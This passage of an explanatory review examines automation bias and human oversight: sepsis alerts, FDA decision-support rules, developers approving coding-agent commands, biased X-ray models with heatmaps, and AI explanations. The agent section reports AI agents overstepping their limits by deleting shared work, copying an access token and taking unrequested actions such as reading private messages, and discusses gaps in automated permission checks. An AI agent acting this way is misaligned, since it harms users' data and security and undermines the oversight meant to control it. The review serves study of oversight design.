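A trial can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which patients or wards get alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, only three of which measured effects on care or patient outcomes. One was a single-centre trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. By three hours, the difference had shrunk to about 5.5 percentage points. This is better evidence that alerts speed up treatment, though faster antibiotics don't necessarily mean fewer deaths.

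*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alert systems (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Some of that reduction may come from staff training and revised treatment rules, which hospitals often introduce at the same time as an alert.

### Fewer interruptions, or better ones

The most direct way to reduce alert fatigue is to make the model more accurate. At the same 60% detection rate, the original Epic model flagged 7 to 14 patients for each one with sepsis, while the second version flagged 4 to 8. Raising the alert threshold also reduces false alarms, but it makes the model miss more cases.

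Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that blocked further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. The rule substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of those left were still false. Silencing spares staff from repeatedly dismissing the same false alarm, but it could hide a real deterioration that begins a few hours after a nurse has checked the patient and found nothing wrong.

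Hospitals can also send alerts to a dedicated team. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid-response nurse reviews the model's output before involving others. In the worked example, suppose this nurse passes on 90% of the 60 true alerts and 20% of the 285 false ones. The ward doctors then receive 111 alerts instead of 345, and nearly half are true, but they are not alerted to six patients with sepsis. The nurse still has to review all 345 alerts, most of them false, but has time set aside to do so.

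Nguyen and colleagues report that Sepsis Watch was associated with faster antibiotic treatment. They also describe Telesepsis, which combined automatic monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations in five emergency departments. The share of patients who received every step of a standard checklist for early treatment rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. The extra nurses and consultations may account for much of that rise, and neither result shows whether staff paid more attention to each alert.

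### The FDA's treatment of urgent advice

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria. In brief, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them.

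The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, under its fourth criterion. It states that the bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the criterion, even if it clearly explains the basis for its output. The guidance lists a sepsis alert as an example of a device.

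According to the slides for the FDA's *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), urgency then counted against software under the third criterion as well. The FDA removed urgency from that criterion in January 2026 and corrected two leftover references later that month. Sepsis alerts remain devices because the fourth criterion still excludes them.

The larger change affects software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA argued that people are more likely to over-rely on one answer than on a list of options. The law firm Sidley objected in *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) that adding unlikely options to a list could do more harm than good when one answer is by far the most probable. Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a single answer still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically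 appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can qualify for this exception, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

Cooley, another law firm, complains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 aeronautics paper. The newer experiments on time pressure only partly support the concern, since hurried people often stuck to an answer they had already formed. The FDA also worries that staff trust urgent advice too much, but at the health system where staff acknowledged 13% of sepsis alerts, the greater danger may have been that they no longer read them.

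## Developers approving an AI agent's commands: attention that fades with each prompt

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out software tasks with little step-by-step direction. A developer describes a goal, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands on the computer to test the result or install other software. Some of these actions can do damage that never shows in the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data and that just reading a file can expose secrets such as passwords.

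Many agents stop and ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists incidents from the company's own log that show why. Agents had deleted work from a shared server after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database.

Anthropic warns that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue. A developer with approval fatigue tends to approve commands because that is the quickest way back to work, whereas hospital staff with alert fatigue dismiss warnings.

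### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people read permission prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the routine one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that allows or blocks an agent's actions without asking the developer.

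| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, so people and software seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands.

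Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's blocking rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made that product the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and someone protecting their own project might read more carefully. Willison (2026), an outside developer who discussed the results in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past the check, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that the check resists deliberate attacks.

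The decline over a session may not show that attention fades, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, and the figures therefore compare different people instead of tracking the same people over time. Testers who never read prompts get through them faster, so they may have made up a larger share of the group that had passed 50 prompts. Randomizing the number of prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one would have removed this problem, but Anthropic did not report doing so.

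Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands in their ordinary work, or assumed that nothing in a paid study could be dangerous.

### How approving becomes a habit

Developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, so they get very little practice at rejecting them. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were harmless.

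If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous, she will see a dangerous one about once a month. Spending ten seconds reading each prompt would take her more than five hours for every dangerous one. Approving without reading saves that time and almost always does no harm. Even when she approves a dangerous prompt, she may not notice, because an agent that reads a password file leaves the code unchanged, and she will then count that approval as safe too.

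People are much better at catching threats when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats. About 34% of the commands were threats, the players knew it was a test, and a typical game lasted only about ten commands. Some of that success came from blocking nearly everything. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The game used different commands and different people from Anthropic's study, so the difference in how common threats were may not explain the whole gap between the results.

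Each prompt also interrupts the work that the agent was supposed to speed up. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Time pressure made this worse, and some interviewees described approving requests or skipping review altogether when they had something to deliver.

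Many developers stop some or all of the prompts from appearing. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with every prompt disabled. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review an agent's actions more closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and asked how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users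 may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were not significantly less likely than others to often approve some actions without a close look (61% compared with 67%).

### Why a plan gets more scrutiny than a command

Before a larger task, Claude Code can present a plan and ask the user to accept it. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests.

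A developer can compare an agent's plan with what she wanted because the plan describes in ordinary language what the agent means to do, but a command may not show its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had seen an approval prompt that showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

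A plan also usually arrives before the work begins, when the developer is still thinking about the task, whereas a command interrupts her after she has turned to something else. Rejecting a plan also helps her by steering the agent toward a result she prefers, while rejecting a command mostly seems to delay the result.

But the 39% doesn't show that people are good at finding dangers in plans. A developer may reject a safe plan because she would rather solve the problem another way, and disappointing plans are surely far more common than dangerous commands. A fair comparison would require hiding the same danger in a plan and in a command, then counting how often people noticed it in each.

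### "Looks Fine to Me": defects that the tests missed

Reading an agent's finished code takes longer than approving a command, and people who do it usually believe they have checked the code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to pass automatic tests before handing in their work, and the instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an error that made the tests fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. The remaining two had a "silent defect", an error that the tests did not catch.

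One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Most of the failures came after some attempt at checking.

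| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check of this kind. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In five more, they had the evidence but misread it.

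In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They had done some checking and wrongly thought it was enough, whereas a developer who clicks through prompts may know that she isn't reading them. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

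A visible failure seemed to sharpen attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after one with a failed test, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may restore trust in the agent.

However, the 11 tasks came from only six people, and fading attention doesn't fully explain the result. Participants fixed about four in ten silent defects both before and after a visible failure. If the extra care had merely worn off, the six people's rate should have returned to about that level, but it fell far below. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty (p = 0.020), though chance could still have exaggerated it.

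Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking about as often as before, but recognised the defect more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice, but the result still suggests that developers may catch fewer defects when nobody tells them about a wrong approval.

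### Fewer and larger decisions

If people read plans but ignore single commands, an agent could ask for approval less often and cover more work each time. Some users seem to want this. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a system for adjusting how often an agent checks in, surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred to be consulted at key milestones.

A plan can't list every command that will follow from it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that developers treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. A sensible plan to tidy up old work could end in a command that deletes colleagues' copies from a shared server. Larger decisions are also harder to make well. More than half of the developers in Wu's survey found it difficult to review large changes or changes across several files.

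*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which fewer prompts did not improve protection. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
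|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An automated check allowed some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person wrote general rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The automated check referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, so these actions made up seven of 10 prompts instead of seven of 18. People still blocked no more of them. Those who wrote rules mostly chose "ask me each time" and then said yes when the assistant asked. People explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in that group.

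Eighteen actions are probably too few to tire anyone, so showing fewer prompts could do little to reduce fatigue. Some participants may also have welcomed help they hadn't requested. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, the results do not support the hope that people will automatically read more carefully when they have less to read.

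A tool could also learn from a developer's past answers and stop asking about actions she usually allows. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, not a settled preference. A tool that treats every click as lasting consent would stop asking even about actions she approved only because she was tired.

### Automated checks, and what they leave to people

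Anthropic's figures strongly support letting software handle routine approvals. If ten in every 10,000 commands were dangerous, people as inattentive as the testers would let through between eight and nine of them, while the software check would let through about one. An agent under the check would have to run nearly eight times as many commands to do as much harm. The margin matters because developers who no longer have to answer prompts can leave agents working for much longer.

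The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a language model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions were not a random sample.

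The check also misses cases. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. An attentive developer could catch this kind of error, because she knows what she meant. Anthropic concedes that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

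The check could make people even less attentive. In the example above, about one in 9,000 of the commands it allowed would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before. Reviewers would also know that each command had already been checked, which makes automation bias more likely. This matters little for people like the testers, who had so little vigilance to lose, but it matters more for developers who read carefully and for work where a single error could do serious harm.

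Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. But developers who have left routine commands to software for months would be out of practice at reviewing, much as endoscopists may lose skill when they rely on AI. High stakes also don't guarantee careful reading. In Wu's survey, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers.

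### Rotating reviewers and planting errors

Another proposal is to change the reviewer. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people for about seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

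The agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality directly and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' work, and rechecking long runs of approvals from one person.

None of these studies tested rotating reviewers. A new reviewer might be less used to saying yes but would also know the project less well, and finding a silent defect depends on knowing what the code is supposed to do. Rotation also suits finished code better than permission prompts, because a colleague who took over the prompts halfway through a task would first have to learn what the developer had asked the agent to do.

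Mitchell and colleagues propose further measures, including enforced breaks, shifts and deliberately planted errors, but do not test them. Planted errors address two causes of the habit, because people encounter errors more often and find out when they have missed one. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and meets a real danger once a month, one harmless test a day would give her a reason to read the prompts that the real dangers don't. Employers could also use the test results to judge staff, and Mitchell and colleagues consider this kind of monitoring workplace surveillance.

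## Clinicians shown a biased X-ray model and its explanations

The prompts that developers approve usually show a command but not what it will do. One remedy is to add an explanation, meaning anything presented with an AI's output to show why the AI gave it, such as a highlighted part of an image or a written reason. The FDA relies partly on explanations when it exempts medical software whose basis a professional can independently review. This protects patients only if the professional recognises a bad basis when they see it.

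Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues tested this in a December 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took an online survey. They read about nine patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep the blood's oxygen and carbon dioxide at safe levels. Each case included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes.

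The clinicians judged the first two cases without AI, to measure their unaided accuracy. For the next six, they saw an AI's ratings of how likely each disease was. As Miliard reports in *JAMA research*, three of these cases had ratings from a sound model and three had ratings from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to also see heatmaps, which coloured the areas of the X-ray that influenced the model most. The other 231 saw only the ratings.

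| Accuracy | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased models | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| No AI (all clinicians) | 73.0% | |

The sound model's ratings raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model's ratings lowered it by 11.3 points. When heatmaps accompanied the biased ratings, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, but Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

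If a hospital's AI behaved like the sound model for most patients and like the biased models for the rest, it would do more harm than good once more than about 20% of patients got biased ratings without heatmaps, or about 33% with them. The 33% figure depends on two small differences between the groups, at least one of which could be due to chance.

### What the heatmaps revealed

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the model's heatmap for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The highlighted areas are outside the lungs and cover features that reveal age, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Another model associated being overweight with heart failure, and its heatmap highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI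 guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these heatmaps obvious and expected participants to notice the problem. But to benefit from a heatmap, a clinician had to know that the colour showed what had influenced the rating, not where the disease was. She then had to notice that the coloured areas were irrelevant, conclude that the rating was unreliable, and diagnose the patient without it. If clinicians had a 70% chance of completing each step, only about 24% would complete all four. In the study, the heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy.

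The model could also be right for a bad reason, since many patients over 80 with respiratory failure do have pneumonia. A clinician who saw colour on the bones might have thought the model had found something subtle there. Each clinician saw only three cases with biased ratings, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern. A developer who looked at heatmaps from hundreds of patients could more easily notice that the model kept relying on the bones. Heatmaps may therefore be more useful for testing a model than for overseeing it case by case.

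The participants were younger than average for their professions and answered a web survey without examining a real patient. Their work was treating patients, and clinicians who specialise in reading images might understand a heatmap better.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further increase. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice raised doctors' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further (p = 0.34), but it did raise the doctors' trust and confidence.

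Explanations do sometimes help experts. A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI advice alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Pesapane's radiologists also made fewer errors with heatmaps, although there were only six of them.

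### When checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that an accurate description of how the AI reached the answer is not enough. They add that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify, which would account for the many disappointing results.

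A maze is one of the exceptions. Finding the exit of a large one can take minutes, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. With a chest X-ray, even a heatmap that correctly marks the lungs doesn't show whether the shadow there is pneumonia or fluid from heart failure, so the clinician still has to make the diagnosis. The dermatologists may have been somewhere in between. They can check whether a mole has the visible feature an explanation names, but that alone doesn't settle whether the mole is cancerous.

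In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) propose that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefits. They ran five studies in which a total of 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI. As they predicted, over-reliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to understand, and how much money was at stake.

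Suppose the AI names the wrong exit 20% of the time, and a participant would spend up to 100 seconds of effort to avoid one wrong answer. Accepting the AI's exit unchecked is then, on average, as bad for the participant as spending 20 seconds of effort.

| What the participant does | Effort | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's exit | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Solves a hard maze herself | 60 | 0 | 60 |
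| Follows a route drawn on the maze | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Works through written directions | 40 | 0 | 40 |

With no explanation, accepting the AI's answer is her best option. A drawn route makes checking the better option, so she checks and catches the AI's errors. Written directions describe the same route but take too long to follow, so she goes back to accepting. If a wrong answer mattered three times as much, the loss from accepting would be 60, and even the written directions would be worth reading. If she could solve the maze in five seconds, she wouldn't need an explanation.

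The result also depends on how often she thinks the AI is wrong. If she thinks it is wrong only 2% of the time, she expects to lose just 2 by accepting its answer, so she won't spend even five seconds checking the drawn route. Overconfidence in an AI can therefore keep her from using a good explanation.

People who can't or don't check an explanation may still take it as a sign that the system is competent, which would make them more likely to accept its answer, whether right or wrong. Jabbour's results neither confirm this nor rule it out, because accuracy with heatmaps was slightly higher for both the sound and the biased models. Two newer experiments tested for this effect more directly.

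### Reasons that make people agree

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people each made 20 judgements about either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right in 67% to 76% of cases. Some also saw an explanation, which the researchers had told the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

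Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). But people followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. This effect tapered off with stronger persuasion, perhaps because people found the most extreme explanations unconvincing. The researchers had expected agreement to increase further.

In an unplanned analysis, the researchers looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling the two apart. Explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions as much as acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more. Since most predictions were right, equal increases would have improved accuracy, so either acceptance of wrong predictions rose considerably more or a small gain went undetected. The extra agreement occurred even though participants learned after every judgement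 whether they had been right.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why explanations can mislead. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The AI had been 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its input data so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the verdict.

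On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one once and corrected only 0.6 of their own mistakes, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. Matschak and colleagues found that, among people with the same trust in the AI, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer of these harmful switches. But people who found it clearer also tended to consider the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both views were associated with more harmful switches. On a standardised scale, the direct effect of clarity on harmful switches was −0.26 and the two indirect effects together were +0.43, for a total of +0.17.

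This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomised who saw explanations, but participants rated the AI's clarity, competence and responsibility only after finishing the task, so those who had followed the AI might have rated it highly to justify doing so. The correlation between seeing explanations and making bad switches was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. The result about responsibility is at least consistent with what Skitka's students reported after the flight simulator.

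### Heatmaps and changed answers

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to judge X-rays of arms, hands and fingers. Each participant received three examinations at random from a set of 21. They judged the images first without AI help, then with the AI's heatmap, and finally with its verdict and percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

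For examinations that showed a fracture or other abnormality, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the heatmap (p = 0.015), then rose to 72.4% after they saw the AI's verdict. Participants may have looked at the marked area instead of the fracture. They also had to guess what the heatmap's colours implied, because they didn't yet know whether the AI had classified the examination as abnormal.

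| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Said the heatmap changed their mind | 23.5% | 14.3% |
| Said the verdict changed their mind | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

The last two rows compare participants' accuracy before they saw any AI output with their accuracy after they had seen all of it. Students and qualified radiographers improved about equally when the AI was right, but students' accuracy fell more when it was wrong. Inexperienced mammogram readers in Dratsch's study showed a similar weakness.

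Only nine of the 21 examinations were abnormal, so a few unusual images could have produced the heatmap result. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on a phone, which may be why their overall unaided accuracy was only 52%. When image quality is poor, people have less evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's output.

### Showing how sure the AI is

An AI can also display its uncertainty, as a percentage, a coloured warning or hesitant wording. This can help people decide where to spend their effort, though it doesn't explain the answer. It works only if the displayed uncertainty is higher when the AI is wrong.

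Rainey's AI did not always meet that condition. It classified one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence, but correctly identified another as abnormal with only 83.6% confidence. A radiographer who used these percentages to decide which result to double-check would have checked the correct one and trusted the incorrect one. The AI had performed well on its original test images but poorly on these hospital images, and an AI's confidence may not fall when its accuracy drops on unfamiliar cases.

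A confidence figure is also unlikely to reveal the kind of bias that Jabbour studied. The model that linked age with pneumonia wrongly gave older patients a high likelihood of the disease because of their age.

Better-matched displays have helped. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by some of the same researchers in which people decided more accurately with a measure of the AI's uncertainty than with its prediction alone. They also cite a 2025 comparison of ways to help people rely on language models appropriately. A permanent disclaimer tended to improve reliance, while alternatives could reduce over-reliance but made people slower. Steyvers's experiments, in which wording matched the model's confidence, and the traffic-light ratings in Qazi's second trial also suggest that better-matched displays help.

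Even an accurate display of an AI's confidence helps only if the person can do something useful with the doubtful cases. Suppose an AI is 90% sure of 60 answers and 65% sure of another 40, and both figures are accurate. It gets 54 of the first group and 26 of the second right, or 80 out of 100. A doctor accepts the 60 high-confidence answers and decides the other 40 cases herself.

| Doctor's accuracy on the 40 doubtful cases | Right answers out of 100 |
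|---|---|
| 75% | 84 |
| 65% | 80 |
| 55% | 76 |

If the images that are hard for the AI are also hard for the doctor, she can make the result worse by taking over. The display is most useful when she has information that the AI lacks, can order another test, or can ask a colleague.

### What the combined evidence shows

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues cited. It combines 370 results published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

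Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these features less attention. This suggestion goes further than the evidence, because an average over many kinds of explanation could hide some that work, such as a drawn route through a maze. The analysis also compared experiments that differed in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence about explanations than a single experiment that randomly assigns them.

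Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
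| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since someone who knows birds can check a suggested species against the photograph, while hardly anyone can check whether a hotel review is genuine.

The same team has since published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a second meta-analysis limited to generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone.

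This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The researchers call this finding exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

Even if explanations caused the gain, people may not have become better at catching errors. In Mishra's used-car experiment, more detailed advice raised accuracy mostly because people agreed with the AI more often. Vaccaro and colleagues report no link between explanations and whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. They do report a link between dividing the work and outperforming the better of the two, for example by giving people and AI different parts of a task (p = 0.031).

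In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) examined over-reliance by reviewing 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often don't improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one study they describe, heatmaps helped radiologists reading mammograms only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the heatmaps tended to promote over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest.

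The review cites evidence that complicated explanations overloaded people, and another study in which people given very simple explanations were the most likely to follow bad advice. These findings are compatible if neither kind of explanation made the answer easier to check. The review may overstate the problem, because Romeo and Conti searched for studies that mentioned automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive biases, and excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations.

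Romeo and Conti think getting people to check the AI's advice more is a more promising remedy. In a study of staff selection, people who reviewed the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling them that the AI could make mistakes led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. In another experiment, cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, reduced over-reliance more than explanations or displays of uncertainty did, although people liked it less.

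## Physicians overseeing a failing heart-sound AI: does judging first help?

The best-known form of cognitive forcing makes people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. If anchoring causes over-reliance, this should reduce it. It should also make it easier to notice when a reliable system begins to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested both ideas on 48 people listening to heart sounds.

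Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were more experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal while looking at two pictures of the sound. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96% of the time in its developers' tests, but set its answers so that its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

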